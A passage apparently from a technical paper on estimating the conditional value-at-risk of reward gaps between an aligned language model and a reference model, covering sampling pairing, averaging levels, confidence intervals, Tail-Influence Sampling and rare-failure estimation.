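CVaR_α(G) ≤ CVaR_α(S) − CVaR_α(R)

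The CVaR of the gap is never higher than the difference between the two models' reward CVaRs, at any tail fraction and for any relationship between the two rewards. Suppose the aligned model scores 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the reference model scores 2 and 0. At α = 0.5, both models have a reward CVaR of 0, so the difference is 0. The gaps are −2 and 2, so their CVaR is −2. The two quantities are equal when the worst gaps occur in the same cases as the reference's worst rewards. Otherwise, subtracting the CVaRs can hide harm, because each model's worst cases may come from different prompts.

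Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, studies the same problem for public policies and product changes, where it is much harder. A jobseeker either gets the new counselling service or doesn't, so nobody ever observes that person's gap. In his simplest example, the outcomes with and without treatment are both normal with standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. The individual gap is then normal with standard deviation √(2 − 2ρ), and

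CVaR₀.₁(G) = mean gap − 1.755 · √(2 − 2ρ)

If ρ = 1, everyone gains the same amount and the CVaR of the gap equals the mean gap. If ρ = 0, it is 2.48 below the mean gap, and if ρ = −1, it is 3.51 below. An experiment shows only the two separate distributions, which are the same in all three cases, so no amount of this kind of data can reveal ρ. The difference between the two distributions' CVaRs equals the mean gap whatever ρ is, so it matches the CVaR of the gap only when ρ = 1, the most favourable case.

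Language models make this easier because the new model and the reference model can answer the same prompts. The evaluator can observe a gap on every prompt and measure how much the two models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. Sampling several answers from each model also helps the evaluator distinguish a prompt that the new model handles worse from one where it had a single unlucky sample.

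The correlation still affects the result, and it favours systems that resemble the reference. Dinçer, Ounis and Macdonald found this with search engines in *Tackling Biased Baselines in the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*. Their criterion measures each engine's gap to a baseline engine on each query and gives losses extra weight. When losses counted eleven times as much as wins, the engine with the best average score came fourth out of eight against one baseline, and the runner-up on average came first. The two swapped places against another baseline, which was built on the same software as the engine with the best average. An engine that does well and badly on the same queries as the baseline has few large gaps in either direction, so it looks safe.

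Dinçer and colleagues accept a single baseline for comparing one system before and after a change, which is also how an alignment step is usually tested. They object to using one to rank unrelated systems. When they replaced the baseline with the average score of all the engines on each query, the bias disappeared, but the risk ranking matched the ranking by average score and so added no information. They doubted that any common baseline could measure risk separately from average quality. By 2014 the organisers of the competition that supplied their data had changed its risk task to use several baselines, and entrants could include one of their own, as Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues (2015) record in *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview*.

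Two language models' responses to the same prompt can also be sampled either independently or with shared randomness. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give both models the same random numbers. A model uses random noise to choose each token (a word or part of a word) from its probabilities. If two models share the noise and have the same probabilities, they choose the same token. In practice this means running both with the same random seed, which is simplest when they share a vocabulary.

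Sharing the noise changes how responses pair up but leaves each model's own distribution of responses alone. The mean gap is therefore unchanged. The variance is not:

variance of the gap with separate noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of the two rewards under shared noise

When the covariance is positive, shared noise narrows the gap distribution, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on standard benchmarks. They also show that win rates, and even rankings of three or more models, can change with the pairing. CVaR must also be able to change, since it depends on the whole distribution of the gap. In Kallus's setting the correlation is fixed and nobody can observe it, whereas here the evaluator sets the correlation within a prompt.

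Shared noise is better for deciding whether an alignment step caused a bad answer. It is less clearly right for describing what users will experience, because a user's session doesn't reuse the random numbers the old model would have drawn. A reported CVaR is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the pairing.

### Comparing a model with itself

Independent sampling has an awkward consequence. Take one model, draw two independent responses to each prompt, and call one of them the selected response and the other the reference. The mean gap is zero. If the rewards for each prompt are normal with standard deviation σ, the gap is normal with standard deviation √2 · σ, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is

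−1.755 · √2 · σ ≈ −2.48σ

Even though the model has not changed, the worst tenth of its gaps averages almost 2.5σ below zero, and at α = 0.01 the average is −3.77σ. σ measures only the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt, because differences between prompts cancel in the gap.

The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a version with outcomes that are either good or bad. If both outcomes are independent fair coin tosses, the average effect is zero, but a quarter of cases go from good to bad. A model that answers a question correctly half the time would show the same 25% of negative flips against itself. (Sheng and Lu avoid this by making both versions pick the most probable token at every step, which leaves nothing to chance.)

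A negative CVaR is not evidence that alignment did damage. A model that improves every response distribution by σ still has a CVaR of about −1.48σ against an independently sampled reference. A uniform improvement would have to be 2.48σ to bring the CVaR up to zero.

One remedy is to average several reference responses to each prompt and subtract their mean reward. With m reference responses, the self-comparison gives

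CVaR₀.₁ = −1.755 · σ · √(1 + 1/m)

which is −2.48σ for one response, −1.96σ for four and −1.83σ for twelve. However many references the evaluator adds, it doesn't rise above −1.755σ. What remains is the spread of the selected responses themselves, which users do experience. The gap now measures whether a response is worse than what the reference model delivers on average, arguably a better question than whether it is worse than one arbitrary sample. Averaging doesn't remove the dependence on who wrote the references. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced their pool of twelve references from two models with six from just one of them, the ratings of the selected set moved by up to 0.09 points.

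Another remedy is to compare the reference model with itself, on the same prompts and with the same number of samples, and report that CVaR alongside the main result. A gap CVaR of −2.3 is unremarkable if the self-comparison gives −2.4, though it would look alarming on its own.

A model can beat the self-comparison just by being more consistent. Suppose a new model gives the same answer every time, and its reward is 0.5σ below the reference model's average on every prompt. The gap then varies only because the reference model's reward varies, and its CVaR is −0.5σ − 1.755σ ≈ −2.26σ. That is better than the self-comparison's −2.48σ, even though the new model is worse on average on every prompt. The mean gap should therefore be reported alongside both CVaR figures.

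Using the same random numbers for both models removes the effect of sampling noise entirely if the models are identical, because their responses are the same and every gap is zero. If the models differ, it removes only the noise their responses still have in common. A fixed reference, such as a human-written answer, removes the noise from sampling the reference but not the noise from sampling the selected model.

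### Three levels of averaging

When each prompt has several responses, "the worst tenth" could mean the worst tenth of all responses, the worst tenth of the responses to each prompt, or the worst tenth of prompts ranked by mean gap. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts. On prompt A the gap is always 2, and on prompt B it is 1 or −3 with equal chance, so the overall mean gap is 0.5. At α = 0.25, the mean gap is −3 over the worst quarter of all responses, −0.5 over the worst quarter of responses to each prompt (averaged across prompts), and −1 over the worst quarter of prompts.

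| Criterion | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled tail | CVaR_α(G) over all prompts and responses | −3 |
| Average of the prompts' CVaRs | E over x of CVaR_α(G given x) | −0.5 |
| CVaR of the prompts' mean gaps | CVaR_α(E[G given x]) over prompts | −1 |

The pooled CVaR is −3, because exactly a quarter of all outcomes are −3 and they fill the tail. The average of the prompts' CVaRs is −0.5, because prompt A contributes 2 and prompt B, where half of the responses have a gap of −3, contributes −3. The CVaR of the mean gaps is −1, because the prompts have means of 2 and −1 and the worst quarter lies entirely within prompt B.

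The pooled tail is never higher than either of the others. The reweighting formula from the previous section, with its imaginary adversary, proves both inequalities at once. The three criteria differ only in the adversary's freedom:

- For the pooled tail, the adversary can move probability anywhere, as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely.
- For the average of the prompts' CVaRs, each prompt must stay as common as it was, so probability can move only among responses to the same prompt.
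- For the CVaR of mean gaps, all responses to a prompt must get the same weight, so probability can move only between prompts.

The pooled tail allows every reweighting that satisfies one of these restrictions, and a minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so the pooled value is never above the restricted ones. In the example, the unrestricted adversary puts all the probability on −3. An adversary that can only reweight responses within each prompt has to leave half the probability on prompt A, which gives 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−3) = −0.5. An adversary that can only reweight prompts puts all the probability on prompt B but can't change the mix of good and bad responses there, which gives −1.

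In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) give another proof of the inequality between the pooled CVaR and the average of the separate CVaRs. They work with losses, and their groups are decisions based on different data samples, but the proof also works for gaps grouped by prompt. The pooled CVaR uses one threshold η for all prompts, while each prompt's own CVaR uses the best threshold for that prompt, which is at least as good as η. Averaging over prompts preserves this inequality. The two criteria are equal only when one threshold is best for almost every prompt.

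One of their examples, converted to gaps, shows that prompts can have identical CVaRs and still have a worse pooled tail. The gap is always −1 on a quarter of prompts. On the rest, it is −2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, every prompt has a CVaR of −1, so the average is −1, but the pooled tail averages −1.25. The pooled tail includes every −2 and −1 before any zeros, whereas the tail of each prompt with a variable gap has to include some zeros.

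Kallus proves the inequality between the pooled tail and the CVaR of mean gaps, with personal characteristics in place of prompts. He also bounds their difference by the average standard deviation within a prompt, divided by 2α. In the two-prompt example, the standard deviations are 0 and 2, so the bound is 1/0.5 = 2, which equals the actual difference between −1 and −3. If a model's responses to each prompt hardly vary, the two criteria are nearly the same.

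The average of the prompts' CVaRs can be higher or lower than the CVaR of mean gaps. In this example it is higher, at −0.5 against −1. If every prompt instead had a gap of 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of the CVaRs would be −1 at α = 0.25 and the CVaR of mean gaps would be 0. The same happens when a model is compared with itself. With independent samples, normal rewards and the same σ on every prompt, the CVaR of the pooled gaps and the average of the prompts' CVaRs are both −2.48σ at α = 0.1, while the CVaR of mean gaps is zero.

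The pooled tail describes bad outcomes as users encounter them and requires only one pair of responses per prompt, so it is the natural default for a report on deployed behaviour. The CVaR of mean gaps helps a developer find kinds of request that the new model handles consistently worse, but averaging over each prompt's responses hides rare disasters.

The average of the prompts' CVaRs is convenient for training because the objective splits into one term per prompt. Liu and colleagues optimise it for a penalised reward rather than the gap. Using the raw reward does less harm here than in the pooled tail. Adding c(x) to every score on a prompt raises that prompt's CVaR by c(x) for every model, so the average rises equally for all models and comparisons between them don't change. The weakness of this criterion is that good prompts offset bad ones. In the two-prompt example, raising prompt A's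 gap from 2 to 4 would lift the average from −0.5 to 0.5, but the users who get −3 would be no better off.

Some authors nest the two operations, computing each prompt's CVaR and then taking the CVaR of those figures across prompts. The nested figure is often lower than the pooled tail, but not always, so it can't serve as a lower bound on it. With the two original prompts and α = 0.5, the nested figure is −3 and the pooled tail is −1. In Besbes and Rieger's example, the nested figure is −1 and the pooled tail is −1.25.

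### Disagreement among raters

So far each response has had a single score, but people disagree about how good a response is. Corvelo Benz and colleagues include a separate source of noise for this disagreement in their model of evaluation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of a three-rater average in HelpSteer2 at about 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the variation in these averages comes from the raters and not the responses. An evaluator can also average or take a tail across raters, and the DARC method described earlier works across raters in this way, on rewards.

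The proof for prompts and responses also applies to raters, so averaging over raters before computing CVaR never lowers it. Suppose that on every prompt nine raters out of ten put the gap at 1 and the tenth puts it at −6. The average over raters is 0.3 on every prompt, so the CVaR of the averaged gaps is also 0.3. If each rater's verdict counts as a separate outcome, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is −6.

The right figure depends on why the tenth rater disagrees. If a different person dissents each time, the −6 may mostly reflect careless labelling, and averaging sensibly removes it. If the same person always dissents, the new model may be consistently worse for one kind of user. The evaluator can check by averaging each rater's gaps over all prompts and taking the CVaR across raters. The result is 0.3 if dissent is spread evenly over the ten raters and −6 if it always comes from one of them. This check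 requires a dataset that records which rater gave each score.

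## Estimating the tail from a finite test set

The CVaR figures so far describe known distributions. In practice, an evaluator has one gap for each of n test prompts and must estimate the tail from a small part of them, such as the eight gaps in the worst tenth of an 80-prompt test set. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2011) describes the same shortage in finance, where a year of 250 trading days leaves 12.5 losses for estimating a 5% tail.

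### The plug-in estimate

The plug-in estimate treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution:

1. Sort the n gaps from worst to best.
2. Compute αn and call its whole part k.
3. Add up the k lowest gaps, plus (αn − k) times the next lowest.
4. Divide the total by αn.

For the twenty gaps used earlier, these steps give −2.6 at α = 0.125, as before. When αn is below 1, the estimate is the worst gap in the sample.

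The same number comes out of the maximisation formula with a sample average in place of the expected value (El Karoui and colleagues write it for losses, as a minimum):

plug-in estimate = max over η of { η − (1/(αn)) Σ (η − Gᵢ)₊ }

This form shows that the plug-in estimate is optimistic on average. For any fixed threshold η, the expression in braces has expected value η − E[(η − G)₊]/α, because each Gᵢ has the same distribution as G. The plug-in estimate is the maximum over all thresholds, so in every sample it is at least as high as the expression at η, and its expected value is at least η − E[(η − G)₊]/α. When η is the true VaR, this lower bound equals the true CVaR. The argument doesn't require the gaps to be independent.

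To see the bias in a small example, suppose the gap is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is −1. With two prompts, the estimate is the lower of the two gaps. It is 1 only when both gaps are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and −1 otherwise. The estimate therefore averages −0.5, which is higher than the true CVaR.

The bias fades as the sample grows, and *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) describes the estimator as biased but consistent. For a continuous gap with density f(q) at the VaR, expanding the maximum around q gives an approximate bias of

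(1 − α) / (2n · f(q))

For normal gaps with standard deviation s, the CVaR estimate from 80 prompts has a bias of 0.03s at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the estimate is the single worst gap, which lies 2.43s below the mean on average. The true CVaR is 2.67s below the mean, so the bias is 0.24s.

### How many prompts the tail needs

Random error is usually the larger problem. In large samples the variance of the plug-in estimate is approximately

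Var[(q − G)₊] / (α²n)

where q is the VaR. El Karoui and colleagues prove a loss version of this for continuous distributions, along with the result that the error is approximately normal. Gaps better than q have a shortfall (q − G)₊ of zero, so the variance of the shortfall is small, but dividing by α² more than makes up for it.

For normal gaps with a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.1, q is −1.28. The shortfall has a mean of 0.0473 and a mean square of 0.0393, so its variance is 0.0371. Dividing by α²n gives the CVaR estimate a variance of about 3.7/n, compared with 1/n for the mean gap. An evaluator therefore needs about 3.7 times as many prompts to estimate CVaR as precisely as the mean. At α = 0.01, the shortfall's variance is 0.00211 and the factor is about 21.

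Longer tails require a larger sample. If the gaps follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, the factor is 1/α − 1/2, or 9.5 at α = 0.1 and 99.5 at α = 0.01. According to Deo and Murthy (2023), the sample needed to optimise a mixture of mean and CVaR also grows on the order of 1/α.

Two well-known chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, have 80 and 805 prompts. The table shows how precisely sets of these sizes can estimate the tail if the gaps are normally distributed, with one gap per prompt. The margins are for a 95% confidence interval, in units of the gap's standard deviation.

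| Criterion | 80 prompts | 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | ±0.22 | ±0.07 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | ±0.42, from 8 gaps | ±0.13, from about 80 gaps |
| CVaR at 0.01 | No usable margin: one gap | ±0.32, from about 8 gaps |

A margin of ±0.1 requires about 380 prompts for the mean, about 1,400 for CVaR at 0.1 and about 8,100 for CVaR at 0.01. Eighty prompts allow only rough conclusions about the worst tenth and are too few to estimate the worst hundredth.

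Real gaps are not normally distributed, so it's better to compute the margin from the data, using the sample's α-quantile for q and the sample variance of the shortfalls. For the twenty gaps at α = 0.125, this gives a 95% interval from −5.0 to −0.2 around the estimate of −2.6.

The calculation can break down when the tail ends exactly between two distinct values. At α = 0.1, any threshold from −2 to −1 fits the twenty gaps, and the standard error is 1.0 at one end of that range and 1.6 at the other. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with scores of 0 and 1 in which a score of 0 has probability exactly α. The true CVaR is 0, so the estimate can only err upward and the normal approximation fails. This problem can affect gaps computed from coarse grades, but it mostly doesn't arise with finely graded reward-model scores.

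### Confidence intervals and what they assume

The bootstrap gives an interval without the formula. The evaluator draws n prompts from the test set with replacement, recomputes the plug-in estimate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results. The proof of optimistic bias also applies to the resampling, so the resampled estimates average at or above the original one. The evaluator can use their average excess as an estimate of the bias and subtract it from the original estimate.

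A bootstrap resample cannot contain a gap worse than the worst one observed. With 80 prompts and α = 0.01, about 63% of resamples include that worst gap, and the estimate from each of them equals it, so the lower end of the interval is the original estimate itself. The interval therefore excludes any true value worse than the estimate, which makes it useless for a safety decision. If the variance of the gap is infinite, bootstrap intervals remain unreliable even in large samples.

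Finite-sample inequalities give a guarantee at any sample size, at the price of an assumption about the range. Many start from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. As *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) puts it to use for quantiles and CVaR, the true distribution function lies everywhere within

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the sample's distribution function, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a limit on one side only, ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ) when δ is at most 0.5.

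The lower confidence limit on the CVaR of the gap is the CVaR computed after raising the sample's distribution function by Δ. This moves a share Δ of the probability from the best gaps to the worst possible gap. Moving probability from the worst gaps to the best possible gap gives an upper limit instead. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) uses that shift to explore promising actions in reinforcement learning, with total reward rather than a gap. Since the band covers the whole distribution function, the limits hold at every tail fraction at once, so they remain valid even if an evaluator chooses α after seeing the data.

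Suppose no gap can be worse than −10, and 805 sampled gaps look like a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At 95% confidence Δ is 0.043, so for α = 0.1 the method replaces 43% of the worst tenth with gaps of −10. The lower limit is −5.5, compared with an estimate of −1.76. With 80 prompts Δ is 0.137, which exceeds α, so the method replaces the whole tail and the limit is −10, the worst value already assumed possible. Getting a limit above −10 takes 150 prompts at α = 0.1 and about 15,000 at α = 0.01.

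Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived limits of this kind in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* and compared them with those of Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. Converted from losses to gaps, Brown's pessimistic limit requires a continuous gap with both a worst and a best possible value, while Thomas and Learned-Miller's requires only a worst possible value. Their paper originally reversed this dependence, and Thomas (2020) corrected it in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. As the tail shrinks, the width of Thomas and Learned-Miller's interval grows like 1/α and the width of Brown's grows like 1/√α, so Brown's can be tighter for very small tails. In Thomas and Learned-Miller's experiments, their own limits were tighter in most cases.

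Both depend on a lower limit for the gap, which a typical reward model doesn't have because its score can be any real number. The worst gap in the sample can't be used as that limit. An evaluator can clip the gaps at −10, but clipping raises CVaR or leaves it unchanged, so a guarantee for the clipped gaps doesn't carry over to the original ones. Grades from 1 to 10 do have a limit, since no gap can be below −9.

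Some bounds depend less on the range of the losses. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the usual range term with the CVaR itself, which narrows the interval if the worst losses are mild. The CVaR then appears on both sides of the inequality, so the bound is hard to compute directly. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) drops the range but assumes that the probability of extreme losses falls at least exponentially. Neither bound covers a reward gap whose tail probability falls only as a power of the gap's size.

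*Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) notes that such finite-sample limits can be very conservative because they ignore the variance in the data, and that normal approximations adapt to it. A normal or bootstrap interval is the sensible choice for comparing research systems, provided the tail contains at least a few dozen gaps. Someone who needs a guarantee should use a bounded score and expect to need many more prompts. No interval can account for a kind of failure that is absent from the sample.

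### Buying prompts or buying responses

If an evaluator samples ten responses to each of 80 prompts, the 800 gaps are not independent, because a prompt that produces one bad gap tends to produce others. Let ρ be the correlation between the shortfalls of two gaps on the same prompt. With m gaps per prompt, the variance of the pooled CVaR is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the gaps were independent. If ρ = 0.3 and m = 10, the factor is 3.7, and the 800 gaps are equivalent to about 216 independent ones. Sampling more responses to the same 80 prompts cannot raise that number above 80/0.3, or about 267. Bootstrap resamples should therefore draw whole prompts, with all their responses.

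For the pooled tail, if new prompts are free, one response to each of many prompts is best. If finding a prompt costs c times as much as producing and scoring one more gap, the variance is lowest at

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With c = 20 and ρ = 0.3, this is about seven gaps per prompt.

The other two levels of averaging need repeated responses to each prompt, because having only a few distorts the estimate. For the CVaR of the prompts' mean gaps, noise in each mean widens the distribution and makes the tail look worse. Suppose the gaps within each prompt and the prompts' true means both have a standard deviation of 1, both distributions are normal, and the overall mean is zero. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is then −1.76. As the number of prompts grows, the estimate tends to −2.48 with one gap per prompt, −1.96 with four, and −1.81 with sixteen, so adding prompts does not remove the bias.

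The estimated average of the prompts' CVaRs is instead too high when each prompt has few gaps, and adding prompts doesn't correct this. With one gap per prompt, each prompt's tail is that gap, so the estimate is the ordinary mean. With ten, the estimate averages each prompt's worst gap, which is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the prompt's mean, while the true CVaR is 1.76 below.

Statisticians call this nested simulation, and Liu and Zhang note that it often converges more slowly than ordinary sampling for the same budget. With m responses per prompt, the distortion shrinks like 1/m and the variance like one over the number of prompts. To balance the squared distortion against the variance, the number of prompts should grow like the budget to the power 2/3 and the responses per prompt like the budget to the power 1/3, as *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE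 on Sieve* (2023) reports. The best split for a particular budget depends on the spreads. For 8,000 gaps in the normal example, with α = 0.1 and only gaps counting toward the budget, the best split is roughly as follows.

| Criterion | Prompts | Gaps per prompt | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled tail | 8,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| CVaR of the prompts' mean gaps | 530 | 15 | 0.10 |
| Average of the prompts' CVaRs | 170 | 47 | 0.10 |

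With the same budget, the estimate of the pooled tail is about three times as accurate, which is another reason to make the pooled tail the default. Better methods can reduce the number of responses needed for the other two. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* reports that, if the conditional mean varies smoothly with the scenario, nearly the whole budget can go to new scenarios when a regression is fitted across them. For language models, this would mean predicting a prompt's mean gap from similar prompts. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) mentions earlier work that estimates CVaR by adaptively choosing which scenarios get more samples.

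### Comparing two methods, or many

To compare methods A and B, an evaluator should run both on the same prompts against the same reference responses. For each prompt, compute

dᵢ = [(q_B − G_B,ᵢ)₊ − (q_A − G_A,ᵢ)₊] / α

with each method's own sample VaR. The standard deviation of these n values, divided by √n, is the standard error of CVaR(A) − CVaR(B). The bootstrap version resamples prompts, keeps each prompt's two gaps together, and recomputes both CVaRs every time. It is wrong to subtract gap from gap first and take the CVaR of the result, because that measures how badly A can lose to B on a single prompt.

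Testing two methods on the same prompts reduces the variance of their difference less for CVaR than for the mean. If two methods with equally variable rewards are compared with the same independently sampled reference response, their gaps have a correlation of 0.5 even if the methods have nothing else in common. This halves the variance of the difference in means. For normal gaps at α = 0.1, however, the correlation between the shortfalls is only 0.27, because the two methods often have their worst gaps on different prompts. The variance of the difference in CVaR therefore falls by just over a quarter, and matching the precision of the difference in means takes 5.4 times as many prompts, up from 3.7 times when the methods don't share prompts. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference in CVaR must be about half a standard deviation of the gap on 80 prompts, or 0.16 standard deviations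 on 805.

Testing many methods and reporting the best adds another bias, because the best estimate partly reflects luck in the tail. If ten methods have the same true CVaR and the correlations above, the best of their estimates on 80 prompts will be about 0.28 standard deviations too high on average, in addition to the plug-in bias. The best of ten mean gaps would be only 0.12 too high. On 805 prompts, the excess for CVaR is 0.09. Checkpoints, prompt templates and training settings count as methods too.

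El Karoui and colleagues show how much harm such selection can do in finance. They repeatedly simulated 250 days of returns on ten stocks and, each time, chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR of loss for a given average return. Among the chosen portfolios with a daily return of 0.1%, the true CVaR of loss ranged from 1.3% to 4%. For language models, the best protection is to select a model on one set of prompts and report its CVaR on another.

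### Tail-Influence Sampling

Most samples provide little information about the tail, so an evaluator might do better by choosing where to sample. Bourigault and colleagues study this for workflows in which a language model answers a question and then reviews its answer several times. Their method, Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS), divides model calls among the possible steps of one workflow. It does not cover the choice of test questions, and its CVaR is that of the workflow's total reward, not of a reward gap.

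The method assumes that the evaluator can start from any intermediate step, for instance by writing a review prompt that contains a given answer and a given confidence. It works as follows:

1. Spend a small part of the budget on a pilot, with the same number of calls for every possible step.
2. Use the pilot to estimate the distribution of total reward and its VaR.
3. For every pilot call, work out how much its outcome moves the estimated CVaR, adding up the effects wherever the same step recurs in the workflow.
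4. Take the standard deviation of these effects at each step as the step's tail influence.
5. Divide most of the remaining calls in proportion to tail influence, share out the rest equally, and estimate CVaR from the new calls alone.

If step g has influence σ_g and receives a share w_g of the N calls, the variance of the estimate is approximately (1/N) Σ σ_g²/w_g. Shares proportional to σ_g minimise this variance, so a step with three times the influence of another gets three times the calls. This rule is called Neyman allocation. The influences must be estimated from a small pilot, which is difficult because they depend on the VaR and on everything that happens later in the workflow.

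A constructed test with ten equally common one-step components comes closest to a fixed set of prompts. The components had the same mean and variance, but in one version only one of them could fall below the VaR. In that version, TIS had 22% of the mean squared error of an equal split with 100 calls per component, and 16% with 400. Its error was about 12% of the error from the allocation designed to estimate the mean. In another version, all ten components mattered equally, and TIS had over four times the error of an equal split because it used some calls on the pilot and then allocated the rest according to noise in the pilot's results.

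TIS also had lower squared error than allocation for the mean in two standard simulations, by 18% on CliffWalking, a grid world with a cliff edge, and by 24% on an inventory problem. Allocation for the mean did better on FrozenLake, another grid world, and the two methods performed equally well on a simulated taxi task.

The main language-model test used 50 ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The model solved each question, then reconsidered, challenged or verified its answer depending on its stated confidence. Each response received a score that favored correct and well-calibrated answers. Each question had 91 possible steps, one for the starting prompt and one for each combination of the ten answers and nine confidence levels. The researchers computed the response probabilities of six models at every step, so they knew the exact CVaR at α = 0.1 and could measure each method's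 error. The table gives the mean squared error relative to an equal split, for workflows of six calls and a budget of 400 samples per step. "Complete runs" means running the workflow from start to finish with the same number of calls.

| Model | Allocation for the mean | Complete runs | TIS | Anchored TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 0.074 | 1.38 | 0.057 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.425 | 0.072 | 0.487 | 0.066 |
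| Granite-4.2-8B | 0.089 | 0.107 | 0.154 | 0.070 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.214 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.440 | 0.055 | 0.411 | 0.056 |
| GLM-4-32B | 1.42 | 0.069 | 1.77 | 0.065 |

Plain TIS had higher error than allocation for the mean on five of the six models, and higher error than complete runs on all six. The pilots had missed rare but important outcomes, so the steps that produced those outcomes got almost no further calls. Anchored TIS corrects this by averaging the tail-based shares with shares based on how often the workflow visits each step. In theory, its error in large samples is at most twice the lowest achievable. In the table, it has the lowest error of these methods for every model except Qwen3-32B.

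Anchoring on visits could explain the improvement without tail influence, so Bourigault and colleagues compared anchored TIS with a matching blend of visit-based shares and shares designed for the mean, using the same pilot. When the score made confident wrong answers nearly worthless, anchored TIS had clearly lower error in 23 of 24 settings, with a squared error 76% to 97% of the blend's. With the original score, its error was clearly lower in 11 of 18 settings and clearly higher in none. Tail influence therefore reduces error, but most of the large reductions in the table come from anchoring.

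Tail influence added nothing over the blend on numerical questions about financial reports from the FinQA dataset. Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini each chose one of eight candidate solutions and reviewed the choice twice, with a score that fell as the numerical error grew. The test used 50 questions that had not been used to design the method. The blend based on the mean was clearly better than anchored TIS in 15 of 16 settings, though only by 3% to 10% on Phi-4-mini, because errors were often rarer than the tail fraction, and CVaR then rises and falls with the mean. The researchers then added a calculator that sometimes reported a figure 100 times too large, and anchored TIS still never clearly beat the blend.

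On FinQA, whether anchored TIS did better than complete runs depended on the model. On Phi-4-mini, with 400 or 800 samples per step, its squared error was 68% to 88% of that of complete runs. When the workflow grew from three calls to six, this ratio fell to between 29% and 41% at 400 samples, because the same review prompts recurred more often and each sample served several stages. On Qwen3-4B, whose choices were nearly deterministic, complete runs were better throughout.

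Lower error did not always lead to better decisions. Phi-4-mini's two review procedures differed in CVaR by only 0.0007, and with 200 samples per step, anchored TIS picked the wrong one 17% of the time, compared with 28% for an equal split, 16% for complete runs, and 14% for allocation by visits. The researchers suggest comparing the tail-based and mean-based shares in the pilot and using anchored TIS only when the two differ enough. This rule picked the better design, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 cases.

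All these errors concern a fixed panel of 50 questions, and the experiments sampled from stored probabilities over two-token responses instead of making live calls. Single-turn answers have no intermediate steps to restart from, but the allocation rule still applies to a fixed set of equally weighted prompts. The evaluator can run a pilot on every prompt and then sample more responses where the shortfall (q − G)₊ varies most, weighting the prompts equally in the final estimate. The same danger applies here too, because a prompt whose rare bad response doesn't appear in the pilot looks safe and gets few further samples.

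## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test set

Suppose one answer in 100,000 has a gap of −100 and the rest look like ordinary test results. A test of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including the failure. Even the true CVaR, calculated from the whole distribution, would hardly change. The failure makes up 0.00001 of all outcomes, so at α = 0.05 it lowers CVaR by only about 100 × 0.00001/0.05 = 0.02. If the other gaps are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for a CVaR estimate from 1,000 answers is ±0.15, more than seven times that effect.

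In 99 tests out of 100, the failure therefore has no effect on the plug-in estimate. In the other one, it is among the fifty gaps in the tail and lowers the estimate by about 2 points, a hundred times its true effect.

The reweighting formula explains why CVaR does so little to detect rare failures. At α = 0.05, the imaginary adversary can make an outcome at most 20 times as common, so a 1-in-100,000 failure becomes a 1-in-5,000 failure. CVaR at ordinary tail fractions describes the fairly common bad answers, and a good value is almost no evidence that catastrophes are absent. At α = 0.00001, CVaR would be −100, but an evaluator would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once.

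Users generate far more answers than a test set contains. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, that would mean 25,000 failures a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, consider probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. The evaluator can instead sample from a distribution in which failures are more common, or extrapolate from the worst results seen so far.

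### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws bad answers more often than the deployed model would, then corrects for the oversampling. The deployed model gives answer y to prompt x with probability p(y|x), and the sampling distribution gives it with probability q(y|x).

1. Choose a q that produces bad answers more often than p does.
2. Draw n responses from q and compute the gap for each.
3. Give each response the weight w = p(y|x)/q(y|x), which is small for responses that q produces too often.
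4. Count each response by its weight instead of counting all responses equally.

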